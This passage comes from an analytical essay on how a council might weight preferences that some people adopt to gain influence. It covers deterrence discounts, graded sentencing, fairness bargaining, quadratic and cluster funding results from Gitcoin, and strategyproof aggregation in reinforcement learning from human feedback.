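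Squaring the harm is a moral judgment. It is reasonable if taking away one person's whole extra say is a greater wrong than taking half from each of two people, but less so if the council cares only about the outcome of votes, where two half losses count the same as one whole loss.

### Little help for the gardeners

In the earlier example, probability weights protect a minority that the test often gets wrong only slightly better than exclusion does. The test wrongly flags 12 of the 30 sincere community gardeners. Exclusion leaves the gardeners 18 of their 30 units, while probability weights leave them about 20 (12 × 0.27 + 18 × 0.93). Their share of sincere people's extra weight rises from 13 to 15 percent, when it should be 20.

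They gain so little because 0.27 is an average for the whole town. If adopters are spread evenly, 60 percent of the flagged gardeners are sincere, so a flagged gardener should get a weight of 0.6 and an unflagged one 0.9. With those weights, the sincere gardeners would have 23.4 units.

But separate weights would attract adopters to the garden, as an exemption would, because they could expect to keep 0.66 of a unit there instead of 0.26. Each adopter who joined for that reason would lower the weight a flagged gardener ought to get.

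### The mildest discount that deters

Now suppose the council cares about deterrence. It leaves unflagged holders at full weight and counts flagged ones at w. An adopter keeps the whole unit if the test misses him and a fraction w if it doesn't, so he can expect to gain (1 − d + dw)g. Changing his values doesn't pay if this is less than c, which means that w has to be below

1 − (1 − c/g)/d.

This is the mildest discount that makes adoption unprofitable. If c is 0.4 of g and the test catches 80 percent of adopters, the limit is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25, so the council can let flagged residents keep just under a quarter of the extra unit. If c is only 0.1 of g, the limit is 1 − 0.9/0.8 = −0.125. The council can't reach that limit by discounting the extra unit, since even excluding it entirely leaves an adopter with an expected gain of 0.2g, twice what he loses. The council would also have to take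 away an eighth of his ordinary vote, or improve the test until it catches more than 90 percent of adopters.

A mild discount is better than exclusion when it is enough to deter would-be adopters. Suppose all 50 would-be adopters have a ratio c/g just above 0.4. Exclusion and a weight of 0.25 both deter all of them, but sincere people lose 15 units under exclusion and 11.25 under the discount.

Real residents would have different ratios. Suppose, as in the comparison of cut-offs, that exclusion fails to deter ten of the 50 and so misplaces 17 units. A weight of 0.25 also attracts everyone whose ratio is between 0.2 and 0.4. If there are 20 such people, 30 residents adopt the value and keep an average of 0.4 of a unit each, or 12 units in total. Adding the 11.25 units taken from sincere people gives 23.25 misplaced units. The discount misplaces fewer units than exclusion only if no more than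 four people are in that range.

### Why the two weights can disagree

In the main example, the accuracy weight is 0.27 and the deterrence weight can be 0.25, but they are close only by coincidence. The accuracy weight depends on the error rates and on how common adopters are. The deterrence weight depends on the detection rate and on what adopters gain and lose, so it doesn't change with the number of adopters in the town.

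The accuracy weight for a flagged preference rises to 0.65 with 10 adopters instead of 50, and falls to 0.02 with 750. If c/g is 0.4, the deterrent weight is 0.25 in both cases. The gap between the two weights is widest when deterrence works completely, because everyone the test flags is then sincere and the accuracy weight is 1.

Courts face a similar conflict. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the common-law standard of proof may give people the strongest incentive to behave well, and that it does not minimise expected error, although legal scholars usually claim it does. Kaplow (2015) compared legal systems designed to find the truth with those designed for their consequences, and found that the differences are often large and sometimes counterintuitive.

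### Why relying on evidence makes it worse

These calculations treat the quality of the evidence as fixed. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2021) studies what happens when evidence gets worse the more a decision depends on it. Search engines have this problem when website owners adjust their pages to rank higher, and colleges have it when applicants study for the admissions test.

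In the town, suppose the council gives each resident a score x for how much she cares about the common, and sets her weight at βx plus a constant. The number β is how strongly weight depends on the score. Frankel and Kartik assume that people respond like this:

x = η + mβγ.

η (eta) is how much the resident would care if there were no reward, and γ (gamma) is how readily she changes in response to one. The number m is higher when changing is easier or more is at stake. The council wants each person's weight to match η, and its loss is the square of the difference. The argument has five steps.

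1. With no reward, β is zero and every score equals η. A council that studied the town at this stage would conclude that scores are perfectly reliable and set β at 1.
2. Once the reward exists, scores rise, but by more for some people than for others. A high score may now come from a resident who always cared or from one who changes easily. Raising β makes the scores less informative, because it magnifies the part that depends on γ.
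3. The council notices and lowers β, people respond to the new rule, and the council adjusts again. It may settle at a fixed point, where β makes the best use of the scores that people have under that same β.
4. A council that can bind itself should go lower still. At the fixed point it already makes the best use of the scores, so a slightly lower β does almost no harm on that side, just as a small step from the bottom of a valley hardly changes one's height. But the lower β immediately makes the scores more informative.
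5. After people respond to the lower β, their scores are more reliable than the rule assumes. The council would then do better to raise β, which is the same temptation to abandon a policy once it works that arises with exclusion.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which m is 1 and η and γ vary equally and are unrelated. The fixed point is 0.68 and the best committed rule is 0.59. The losses below follow from their formulas. Information loss comes from what the council can't learn from the scores, and misallocation loss comes from using the scores badly.

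| β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the scores) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.59 (best committed rule) | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (fixed point) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 1 (assume nobody responds) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

A council that expects no response does as badly here as one that ignores the scores. A council that binds itself does only about 9 percent better than it would at the fixed point, though Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be much larger when people who naturally score high are the least inclined to manipulate. Once residents have adjusted to 0.59, the council would like to raise β to 0.74. If it does, and keeps readjusting as they respond, it ends up back at 0.68.

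### What has to hold for values

The model is about manipulated data, so several things have to be true before it applies to values.

The reward has to change some residents more than others. If it raised everyone's concern by the same amount, the council could subtract that amount and recover η exactly. Such differences are plausible, since some people can probably steer their own values more easily than others.

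The result also requires that the council care only about what people would value without the reward. Frankel and Kartik treat manipulation as gaming that produces nothing useful, but adopters may help look after the common. If the council wants more of that help, it should raise β, and the result may reverse. The result can also reverse if the council admires γ itself, perhaps because it sees readiness to change as a sign of public spirit. In the numerical example, this happens when γ makes up more than about 38 percent of what the council wants to reward.

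The equation also depends on the response shrinking as soon as β does, which is a harder condition to meet. A website owner may well stop buying links when they no longer help, but an adopter will probably keep caring about the common after the council cuts the reward. A lower β would then discourage future adopters without making current scores more reliable, so the council has to commit to the lower β before people change their preferences.

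The model covers only rules in which weight rises linearly with the score. Frankel and Kartik (2020) say in slides on the same work that other rules can typically do better. A test that only flags people or clears them would need a separate analysis.

Even where the conditions hold, the model supports rewarding everyone's measured concern less, not just that of suspects. It supports a discount for suspects more directly if x is a score for evidence of sincerity, such as old photographs and past donations. Some residents can manufacture such evidence more easily than others, so a flatter rule would narrow the gap in weight between people with good and bad scores. That favors partial weight over exclusion, although a narrower gap also deters fewer people from adopting the value.

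### Sentences that reflect doubt

Criminal courts have a similar choice when they think a defendant is guilty but aren't certain. Fisher writes that medieval courts usually required two witnesses for "full proof" of a serious crime, but one witness could amount to half proof and justify a lighter punishment. Modern courts officially convict or acquit, and any doubt that remains after a conviction is not supposed to affect the sentence.

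In practice, the severity of punishment often depends on the certainty of guilt. Jurors in American capital cases sometimes spare a defendant's life because of lingering doubt about guilt. Plea bargains, which resolve about 95 percent of felony cases in the United States, tend to be more generous when the evidence is weaker. A criminal jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of two murders, and a civil jury, applying a lower standard of proof, later held him liable for one of the deaths. Teichman (2018) argues that legislators also tie severity to certainty in how they define offences.

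Lando (2004), in *The Size of the Sanction Should Depend on the Weight of the Evidence*, defends openly giving shorter sentences when the evidence of guilt is weaker. Punishing an innocent person doesn't deter offenders who understand that he is innocent, so a year in prison deters more, on average, when guilt is more certain. Suppose that two kinds of trial are equally common, and that the evidence makes guilt 99 percent certain in the first and 90 percent certain in the second. The court could impose three years in both, or five years in the first and one in the second. The total time in prison is the same, but the varied sentences raise a guilty person's expected punishment by about 3 percent and more than halve the expected time that innocent people serve.

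The council can do something similar by separating strong flags from weak ones. Under the earlier figures, the lenient cut-off flags 25 adopters and 3 sincere holders. The strict cut-off adds 15 adopters and 12 sincere holders, whose flags are weak because there is less evidence against them. If the council counts all 55 at 0.25, an adopter can expect to keep 0.4 of a unit, and sincere people lose 11.25 units in total. If it excludes those with strong flags and counts those with weak flags at 0.67, an adopter can still expect to keep 0.4, but sincere people lose about 7.

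### Whether grading leads back to a cut-off

Fisher points out that if punishment deters most where guilt is most certain, Lando's reasoning seems to imply that all punishment should be concentrated in those cases. That would support the all-or-nothing system Lando wanted to replace.

The council's arithmetic supports the same conclusion. If the council could divide the weak flags into finer grades, it could exclude the more suspicious residents in that group and count the others in full. This would spare more sincere people while keeping an adopter's expected weight at 0.4. With fine enough evidence, the council would use a single cut-off and give almost nobody partial weight. So if harm is proportional to the weight lost, partial weights are mainly useful when the evidence comes in a few coarse grades.

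Siegel and Strulovici (2021), in *Judicial Mechanism Design*, reach a similar conclusion for courts that let defendants admit guilt in return for a fixed sentence. For defendants who deny guilt, the best rule is no punishment if the evidence against them is below a cut-off and the maximum punishment if it is above. Of all the rules that are equally hard on innocent defendants, this one makes a false denial least attractive to guilty ones. The result depends on the court being able to commit to the rule in advance, because under the ideal rule only innocent defendants deny guilt, and the court must still punish some of them.

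The case for grading is stronger when harm is more than proportional. In *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, Siegel and Strulovici (2019) show that adding a lighter sentence for weaker convictions improves on the best possible system with one kind of conviction, without lengthening anyone's sentence or making anyone's conviction more likely. The original sentence balances the benefit of punishing guilty people against the harm to innocent ones. Weaker convictions include relatively more innocent people, so the sentence is too long for that group.

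If the council squares the harm, as before, its best single weight for all 55 flagged residents is 0.27. Of the 27 with weak flags, 12 are sincere, so the council can raise the weight of all 27 to 0.44 and leave the other 28 at 0.27 without anyone losing anything. But Siegel and Strulovici assume that the original penalty could have been harsher and is not far too lenient. A council that already excludes everyone it flags, and would penalize them more harshly if it could, doesn't meet that condition.

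Lando also worried that graded sentences might change how hard lawyers look for evidence. Siegel and Strulovici found that adding a third verdict increases the amount of evidence worth gathering at some levels of suspicion and reduces it at others. Similarly, a council that can give a preference partial weight might settle for doing so when a few more questions would have cleared the resident.

### The insult of a fraction

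Lando considers the objection that punishing people differently for the same offence is unfair. He replies that courts already do this, because they acquit some guilty people and sentence others harshly. The reply also works for the council. When the test flags only one of two equally sincere gardeners, excluding that gardener's preference treats the two more unequally than reducing its weight would.

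Fractional votes also reveal whom the council suspects. If the council excludes a resident's preference, she has one vote, like most people in town. If it discounts the preference instead, she has more say, but her total of 1.27 votes identifies her, because only suspects have fractional votes. If the council uses probability weights, anyone who sees the number can work out that it thinks she is 73 percent likely to have changed her values for influence. Fisher quotes Michel Foucault's description of the old system of partial proofs, in which "slight evidence of a serious crime marked someone as slightly criminal".

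Siegel and Strulovici analyse a related case. When they wrote in 2019, a Scottish court could acquit someone as "not guilty" or as "not proven". The second verdict carried no punishment but suggested that the defendant was more likely to be guilty. If an ordinary acquittal already leaves people under suspicion, splitting it into two verdicts can clear those with the least evidence against them. If it doesn't, the split stigmatises some people who would otherwise have been free of suspicion.

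A discount is better than exclusion for a flagged sincere resident only if the fraction she keeps is worth more to her than the added embarrassment. At w = 0.25, even slight embarrassment could outweigh the benefit. Some people might still prefer a small say to none, and the council could reduce the insult by telling only the resident what her weight is. It could also set a single discount for deterrence and explain that the number doesn't estimate anyone's honesty. That explanation might not comfort a resident who has cared about the common for years and now has her preference counted at a quarter of its full weight.

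### When copying is cheap

A fixed discount limits what each adopter gains but not how many adopters there are. Suppose a developer organises free weekends on the common that reliably turn people into enthusiasts, so that changing one's values takes almost no effort. As c approaches zero, the deterrent formula gives a negative weight for any test that misses some adopters, so no discount deters people from adopting the preference.

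At w = 0.25, each adopter keeps 0.4 of a unit on average and the 150 sincere holders keep 138.75 units in total, so it takes 347 adopters to match them. Adopters can also match the sincere holders under exclusion, but that takes 675 adopters.

Probability weights adjust to the number of adopters, so the total weight stays at 150 however many there are. This protects the rest of the town from a growing bloc, but it doesn't protect sincere holders. With 750 adopters, even a resident the test clears gets only 0.47 of a unit, and adopters hold 86 of the 150 units. A cap on the total weight behind the common would protect the rest of the town equally well without judging anyone's motives.

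Similarly, in Frankel and Kartik's numerical example, making scores three times as easy to manipulate lowers the best β from 0.59 to 0.33, and making them ten times as easy lowers it to 0.16. As manipulation becomes easier without limit, the best β approaches zero, and the council should ignore the scores.

### Small weights under majority rule

A vote counted at a quarter weight doesn't always have a quarter of the influence. Suppose the town votes on whether to keep the common green. Without the extra units of the 55 flagged residents, there are 1,000 units for keeping it and 1,010 for paving it, and all 55 want to keep it. At full weight they add 55 units and win. At 0.25 they add 13.75 and still win. At 0.15 they add 8.25 and lose, as they would if their extra units were excluded. If there were 1,100 units for paving, they would lose even at full weight.

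The discount therefore changes the result only when it crosses a threshold, which was 0.18 here and will be different in the next vote. An organised group can also offset the discount by recruiting more supporters. At a weight of 0.15, 67 flagged supporters would have been enough to win.

This also affects deterrence, because the formula assumes a quarter of a unit is worth a quarter as much to an adopter as a whole unit. That may be roughly true when many residents have fractional votes and nobody can predict the margin. But if only one resident has a fractional vote and all the others are whole, weights of 0.05 and 0.95 give her the same influence, since either can only break a tie.

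The problem largely disappears when the council divides something instead of choosing a winner. If it splits a budget between the common and the car park in proportion to the votes, a preference given a quarter of the usual weight moves a quarter as much money.

For yes-or-no decisions, the council could use a lottery, counting each flagged preference in full with probability 0.25 and otherwise not at all. Someone with a flagged preference would then have a quarter of the chance of deciding the vote that she would have if the council always counted it. Braverman and Garg argue in a 2019 paper, mentioned by Frankel and Kartik, that random decisions can make classification more accurate and reduce what people spend on manipulation. But in the vote on the common, the 55 residents need eleven of their extra units to count, and about one time in six, fewer would. The town would then fail to protect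 the common because of the draw, although nobody had voted differently.

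## Limiting influence without judging motives

Exclusion and down-weighting both start from a judgment about a person's motives. A council could instead choose a rule under which nobody gains much by adopting a preference to gain influence, and apply it to everyone. There would be no false positives, because the council would not flag anyone. Sincere people can still lose influence under such a rule, and some lose much more than others.

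### Accepting unfair terms at a price

One such rule comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, which asks how two agents should bargain when they disagree about what is fair. In his example, they play four rounds of a game in which each chooses whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points for a round in which both cooperate and 2 for a round in which neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. They can read each other's source code, so they can make binding agreements.

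Suppose the first player thinks both should cooperate throughout, for 12 points each. The second thinks this favors the first player, and that it would be fair for the first to get 11 points and the second 13.

| Outcome | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Fair, according to the first player | 12 | 12 |
| Fair, according to the second player | 11 | 13 |
| Yudkowsky's compromise | 10 | 11 |
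| No agreement | 8 | 8 |

If the first player accepts the second player's terms, 11 points to 13, other agents have a reason to develop ideas of fairness that suit them. If both players insist on their own terms, they get 8 each. Yudkowsky suggests that the first player accept 10 to 11. The second player then gets 11 points, fewer than the 12 he would have had under the first player's terms, so his different idea of fairness has gained him nothing. The second player can accept for the same reason, since the first player gets 10 points instead of the 11 that the second player considers fair.

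To reach such a compromise, each player prepares a list of acceptable outcomes, starting with the one he thinks is fair. Yudkowsky's example is (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98), with the player's own points first. Each step down the list gives both players fewer points, and the player who made the list loses more. If the two lists don't meet before the terms become too lopsided, the players make no deal.

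The first player never has to ask why the second holds his view. The second gets 11 points whether he talked himself into it for the sake of the extra point or has believed it all his life. Honest disagreement still lowers their combined score from 24 points to 21, but without a deal they would get only 16.

Refusing some unfair offers at random, as Udell's traders do, has the same effect. Suppose two groups in the town must agree on how to split a $12,000 grant or lose it. The parking campaigners think $6,000 each is fair, but the friends of the common ask for $7,000 and offer them $5,000. The campaigners should accept with probability just under 6/7. The friends then average slightly less than $6,000 and the campaigners about $4,300, and the town loses the grant about one time in seven.

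### When the other side wants something new

This protects the campaigners only if they know what the friends want. Suppose the friends say they need $2,000 for new signs before any other spending on the common is worth anything to them. The grant is then worth only $10,000 to the two groups together, or $5,000 each if shared equally. A split of $7,000 for the friends and $5,000 for the campaigners therefore looks fair, and the campaigners accept it every time.

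If the friends made up the need for signs, they gained $1,000 by lying. They gained just as much by their old standards, without lying, if they deliberately made themselves want signs. The method therefore removes the gain from adopting a convenient idea of fairness, but not from adopting a convenient want. Tom Shlomi's remedy was to bargain with an agent as if it still had its original utility function. To use it, the campaigners would have to find out whether the friends had changed, which is the judgment they hoped to avoid.

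A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised a more basic problem: multiplying all of an agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its behavior, so there is no fixed way to compare one agent's points with another's. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he was assuming a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asking only how to use it. He also warned that the other side's alternatives matter. A buyer who gets half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price hasn't lost anything if he can buy the other half from another seller on the same terms.

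### How large the penalty should be

Another commenter, Stuart Armstrong, proposed giving each player what the other thinks is that player's fair share. In the example, the first player would get 11 and the second 12, one point more each than under Yudkowsky's compromise.

The drawback is that the second player gets 12 points whatever his own idea of fairness is, so he could claim that the first player deserves only 9 without losing any points. One reply described "pirates", who choose whatever is worst for the other side when their own payoff is unaffected. Even a small penalty would deter them. Without one, a player could also threaten to change his idea of fairness unless the other side made concessions.

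A further comment described the size of the penalty as a trade-off. A larger penalty gives others a stronger reason to accept one's own idea of fairness, but two people who honestly disagree do best with no penalty. The council faced much the same trade-off when it set its cut-off, except that this penalty applies to every honest disagreement, not just those a test gets wrong.

Someone also asked how the method would work with more than two players, and whether some players should be able to get more than their fair share at others' expense. A town would need an answer because it has many groups and no single opponent who can refuse a deal.

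### Matching small donations

Quadratic funding was designed for large groups from the start. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design For Funding Public Goods*, proposed it as a way for a government or charity to add money to people's donations. If donors give a project the amounts a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₙ, the project receives

(√a₁ + √a₂ + … + √aₙ)².

One person who gives $100 directs $100 to the project. A hundred people who give $1 each direct $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. Because the formula takes the square root of each donation, each additional dollar from the same donor has less effect, and a wealthy donor can't easily outweigh many small donors.

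The formula has a precise justification if donors care only about their own benefit. Let S be the sum of the square roots, so that the project receives S². If a donor who has given a dollars gives one more, the total rises by about S/√a dollars. She stops giving when that extra money is worth a dollar to her, so the last dollar the project receives is worth √a/S dollars to her. These amounts add up to one dollar across all donors, so the last dollar spent brings the town a dollar of benefit in total, which means the project is funded at the right level.

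This result fails if some donors give partly for other people's sake. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the formula then overspends. In their example, one project benefits two people and another benefits one person, whose many friends donate on his behalf. If he has enough friends, his project gets the entire subsidy, although the other project does twice as much good.

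The formula also gives organizers a strong reason to change what people care about. When a hundred people have given a dollar each, one more dollar from a new donor raises the total from $10,000 to $10,201. Advertising can be an easier way to raise more money than doing better work. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed funding rounds for Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that has used quadratic funding since 2018. Six complained that the formula gave too much to the most popular projects, and several called it a popularity contest.

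### Two donors and a fake project

A few people who are willing to cheat can obtain the subsidy without persuading anyone. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* (Buterin, 2019) describes two donors who each put $M into a fake project that pays everything back to them. The formula gives the project (2√M)² = 4M, so they double their money. If the subsidy comes from a fixed fund, they can take nearly all of it by making M large enough. A single person can do the same with false accounts, since a hundred accounts that give $1 each direct $10,000.

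Buterin's solution starts by splitting the subsidy into pairs of donors. Expanding the square shows that each pair who gave a and b to the same project adds 2√(ab) to its subsidy. He multiplies that amount by

L / (L + T),

where T measures how much the two donors give to the same projects overall, and L is a limit that the organizers choose. To find T, they work out √(ab) for each project the two have in common and add up the results. The more often two people support the same things, the less their agreement counts.

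Suppose L is $10. If two cheats each put $1,000 into a fake project, T is 1,000 and their subsidy falls from $2,000 to $19.80. The subsidy stays below $20 however much they put in. But the limit applies to each pair, so the possible loss grows quickly with the number of cheats. A hundred could extract up to $99,000. Buterin suggests a lower limit for accounts whose owners have done less to prove they are real people.

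The discount applies to honest donors too. If a hundred people each give $1 to the common and share no other cause, the discount cuts the common's subsidy from $9,900 to $9,000. If they also each give $1 to each of nine other conservation projects, the common's subsidy falls to $4,950. When a commenter raised the case of people who support every climate project, Buterin conceded that the formula "discriminates against genuinely strong preferences" more than ordinary quadratic funding does. He thought this was often desirable because close groups already have ways of cooperating, such as social pressure, and so need the subsidy less.

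The formula can also favor an adopter over a lifelong supporter. If 99 conservationists each give $1 to the same ten projects, including the common, a hundredth who does the same adds $99 to the common's subsidy. Someone who came to care about the common for the sake of influence, and gives $1 to it but nothing to the other nine projects, adds $180.

This would matter to the council if it followed another commenter's suggestion to give less weight to people whose votes had matched in past polls. The sincere holders, who have voted together for years, would lose the most. The adopters voted for parking until recently, so they would look like independent supporters.

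### Counting agreement between groups

Buterin compares individual donors. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023), in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, introduced methods that use information about social groups, one of which became known as cluster matching. The version that Miller, Weyl and Kanich describe works like this:

1. The organizers list the relevant groups and how strongly each donor belongs to each. A donor's memberships add up to 1.
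2. For each pair of groups, they add up the project's donations from people who belong only to the first group, and separately from people who belong only to the second, counting each donation in proportion to the donor's membership.
3. They multiply the two sums and take the square root, which gives that pair's contribution to the subsidy.
4. They add up the contributions and scale every project's subsidy to fit the available fund.

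Suppose a town has two clubs, one for conservation and one for drivers, and nobody belongs to both. A hundred people give $1 each to the common. If 50 come from each club, the common's subsidy before scaling is $100, because the calculation counts each pair of groups twice, once in each order. If 90 are conservationists and 10 are drivers, the subsidy is $60. If all are conservationists, it is zero.

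Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated the supporters of each project as a group. Under the published formula, a project whose donors give to nothing else gets no subsidy, however many donors it has. Donors can avoid this by giving to other projects too. One of the managers thought this was good because it would bring in more donations, but it also lets a strategic donor appear to have broad interests.

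Community Notes, which adds context to posts on the social network X, uses a related idea. According to *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford, a statistical model first accounts for the tendency of like-minded people to rate the same notes highly. The system selects a note only if it still scores well after this adjustment, so support from one political side is not enough.

### What happened in funding rounds

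Miller and colleagues (2025) count 38 rounds on Gitcoin since late 2023, which together distributed about $4.5 million. Organizers could choose the method, and 32 rounds used cluster matching or a blend of it with ordinary quadratic funding. All eight managers thought cluster matching distributed money better. In simulations with 25 donors in five groups, it produced at least as much total benefit as ordinary quadratic funding, though the simulations covered only one project with no limit on the subsidy.

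*[GG22 Retrospective]*, a report on a 2024 round with 17 projects and a $25,000 fund, gives results under both formulas. Here are five of them:

| Project | Quadratic funding | Cluster matching |
|---|---|---|
| VoiceDeck | $5,000 | $3,138 |
| Giveth | $4,110 | $2,078 |
| Allo Hacker Abode | $1,723 | $612 |
| Karma GAP | $993 | $2,060 |
| Open Source Observer | $872 | $2,447 |

The organizers explain that VoiceDeck and Giveth lost money because they had many donors who gave to nothing else. Giveth is a donation platform that has also used cluster matching in its own rounds. Giveth's *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) reports that in one of these rounds, 58 of 75 projects received more than they would have under ordinary quadratic funding and 15 received less.

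These comparisons show who gains and loses, but not whether the losers were manipulating the system. They also apply both formulas to the same donations, although people might have given differently if they had expected the other formula.

### Close communities that agree sincerely

Some of those who lost out were probably sincere. Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, from 2024, drew a complaint from ICDevs, a project whose supporters mostly came from outside the Ethereum blockchain community. The project ranked 271st out of 274 in subsidy received per dollar donated. A Gitcoin staff member found that more than 80 percent of its donors had passed the test for fake accounts, and suggested that they might not be diverse enough in the projects they supported. The case isn't clear-cut, because the project had also received 46 small donations that seemed to come from someone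 spreading money across a hundred projects.

WalletX, another project, had the most donors and the most donations in its category but came second in subsidy. It had asked well-known friends to rally their communities. Joel Miller, who helped invent cluster matching, replied that newcomers who gave only to WalletX would have had less effect on the result. The formula treats such newcomers alike whether they admired the project or were just doing a friend a favor.

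One of the managers Miller and colleagues interviewed said that cluster matching penalizes people who reach the same conclusion independently. If several donors watch which projects deliver good work round after round, they will support the same ones, and their donations will look like those of a clique. The council's community gardeners would have the same problem, because they probably support many of the same causes. The formula would discount their agreement even if nobody suspected them of anything.

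Gitcoin's *GG22 Ma Earth Grants Round Retrospective* reports that the team behind one environmental round left out cluster matching because it was too unfavorable to projects that were new to the platform. Gitcoin's *GG21 CCN Climate Solutions Retrospective* reports that the organizers of a climate round instead blended the two formulas, after cluster matching flattened the results in tests. Blending reduces the discount for both close communities and cheats.

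Gitcoin used the discount alongside testing. In the 2024 program, it also excluded 42 percent of participating accounts as probable fakes. It is easier to establish whether an account belongs to a real person than why that person cares about a project, but Gitcoin admitted that its detection model still sometimes mistakes new users for fakes.

### Letting the middle ballot decide

A median rule limits each person's influence regardless of whom she agrees with. Suppose five residents want the town to spend $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000 a year on the common. The average and the median are both $30,000. If the last resident asks for $150,000 instead, the average rises to $50,000, which is what she wants. The median stays at $30,000, because her ballot is still one of two above it.

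Nobody can gain by misreporting under this rule, as long as each resident has a favorite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and call a rule strategyproof if reporting honestly is always a best strategy. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when voters may rank the options in any order.

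However, a median ignores how far people are from the middle. Suppose 51 residents want to spend nothing on the common and 49 want to spend $100,000. The median is zero, so the 49 have no effect, while an average would give the common $49,000. The sum of everyone's squared distance from the result is almost twice as large for the median as for the average.

For a single number, the worst case is twice as bad as the best possible result. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, find the equivalent limit for a formula fitted to people's reports, such as one that predicts house values from size and location. Their strategyproof rule keeps the squared error to at most the smallest possible error multiplied by one more than the number of coefficients, so a formula with three coefficients has at most four times the minimum error. They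 also prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower multiple, even if it chooses at random between strategyproof rules.

A rule can be more accurate if it only has to ensure that people gain nothing from lying on average. For people who care about the size of their own error rather than its square, Huang and colleagues find a randomized rule that meets this weaker standard and keeps the squared error below twice the minimum for any number of coefficients. The rule picks a few people at random, fits their reports exactly, and then fits everyone else's as closely as it still can. Huang and colleagues also cite a 2015 laboratory study by Perote and colleagues, in which people misreported more under ordinary least squares, the standard method, than under a strategyproof one.

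### Training a model on people's ratings

Developers often train AI models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of the model's responses, a program estimates their preferences from these choices, and training steers the model towards those preferences. A rater who understands this process may exaggerate their own preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that two existing methods for combining people's ratings can be manipulated in this way. For one method, they construct a case in which a single rater ruins the result for everyone by overstating a preference about something nobody cares about.

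The paper also proves that, without further assumptions, any fully strategyproof method can produce a model that achieves only a fraction of the best possible average benefit. With ten raters, that fraction can be as low as a tenth. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

To get around the limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that training can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behavior independently. For example, training could make the model more formal without making it wordier. Their method has four steps.

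1. It estimates how much each rater values each feature.
2. It works out a range around each estimate, since a limited number of comparisons leaves some doubt.
3. It takes the median across raters for each feature, which gives a range of possible medians.
4. It chooses the behavior that does best under the least favorable of those medians.

The result is approximately strategyproof. Errors in the estimates can shift the median and give a rater some reason to lie, but the limit on her gain is proportional to √(features / comparisons per rater), so four times as many comparisons halve it. The guarantee also requires that her comparisons cover everything the model might do, because a false report could push the model towards behavior that nobody would otherwise have considered.

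The loss of accuracy has two parts. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the shortfall from the best possible average benefit is at most

√(features / raters) + raters × √(features / comparisons per rater).

The first part of the penalty comes from using a median instead of an average. It shrinks as more raters take part, provided the median gets close to the average, which may not happen if opinions are lopsided, as in the vote of 51 to 49. The second part comes from errors in the estimates and grows with the number of raters. Four times as many raters halve the first part, but each would have to make sixteen times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing. Even if all the raters sincerely want the same thing, only the first part disappears. These are upper limits from a theoretical paper, and they don't show how much accuracy a real system would lose.

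Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which ways of combining preferences are strategyproof, leaving aside the difficulty of estimating those preferences. One option is to hold a separate vote on each choice the model will face and count only which side each person takes, so that exaggeration has no effect. Another is to pick one participant at random and follow her wishes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) still lists strategic feedback as unsolved and argues that developers have to design incentives, sampling and aggregation together.

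### Whether the guarantee covers changed values

All these guarantees concern false reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, hold each rater's true preferences fixed and ask whether she would gain by misreporting them. What the rule responds to determines whether such a guarantee also covers someone who really changes her preferences.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule is strategyproof exactly when it works like a menu. Other people's reports determine which options are available to a participant, and the rule gives her the one she likes best according to her own report. The resident who wants to spend $20,000 on the common faces four other ballots, for $10,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $50,000, so his own ballot can bring about any result between $30,000 and $40,000. He gets $30,000, the closest to what he wants. If he came to want $45,000, he would get $40,000, which is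 worse by his current values. Changing his values can only get him a different option from the same menu, and he already gets the one that is best by his current values.

If a rule depends only on ballots, an honest ballot from someone whose values have changed has the same effect as an identical dishonest ballot from someone whose values haven't. So if voters can't gain by lying under such a rule, they can't gain by changing their values to influence the result either. Kleine Buening and colleagues write only about misreporting, but the same reasoning extends their bound to raters who really change what they want.

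The council's original rule is different because it depends on more than ballots. Someone who really comes to care about the common gets more weight in every vote, and with it a larger menu, so a guarantee against lying doesn't discourage the council's adopters. A developer that gave more weight to raters with particular values would create the same incentive.

Even a rule that looks only at ballots leaves two gaps. A change of values may affect how other people behave, as it did for the agent that made itself hate any share below $80. Someone else may also change a voter's values. In a hypothetical town of 1,001 residents, favorite budgets for the common run from nothing to $100,000 in steps of $100, so the median is $50,000. If a developer's free weekends lead 50 residents who wanted less than the median to want far more, the median rises to $55,000. The result is the same whether those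 residents now want $60,000 or $1 million, so the rule limits how much each convert can move the budget, but it doesn't limit the number of converts.

To get this protection, the council would have to stop giving extra weight to people who care about the common. The sincere holders, whom the council wanted to hear more from, would then lose all 150 of their extra units, compared with only 15 under exclusion.

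## Appeals, second tests and voluntary disclosure

A council that keeps the extra weight needs a way to decide who gets it. In the running example, excluding everyone the test flags takes a unit from each of 15 sincere residents. The council can return some of those units by hearing appeals. It can also offer a smaller weight, without a test, to anyone who doesn't claim the full one. Both policies use each resident's own knowledge of how he came to care about the common, which the council lacks.

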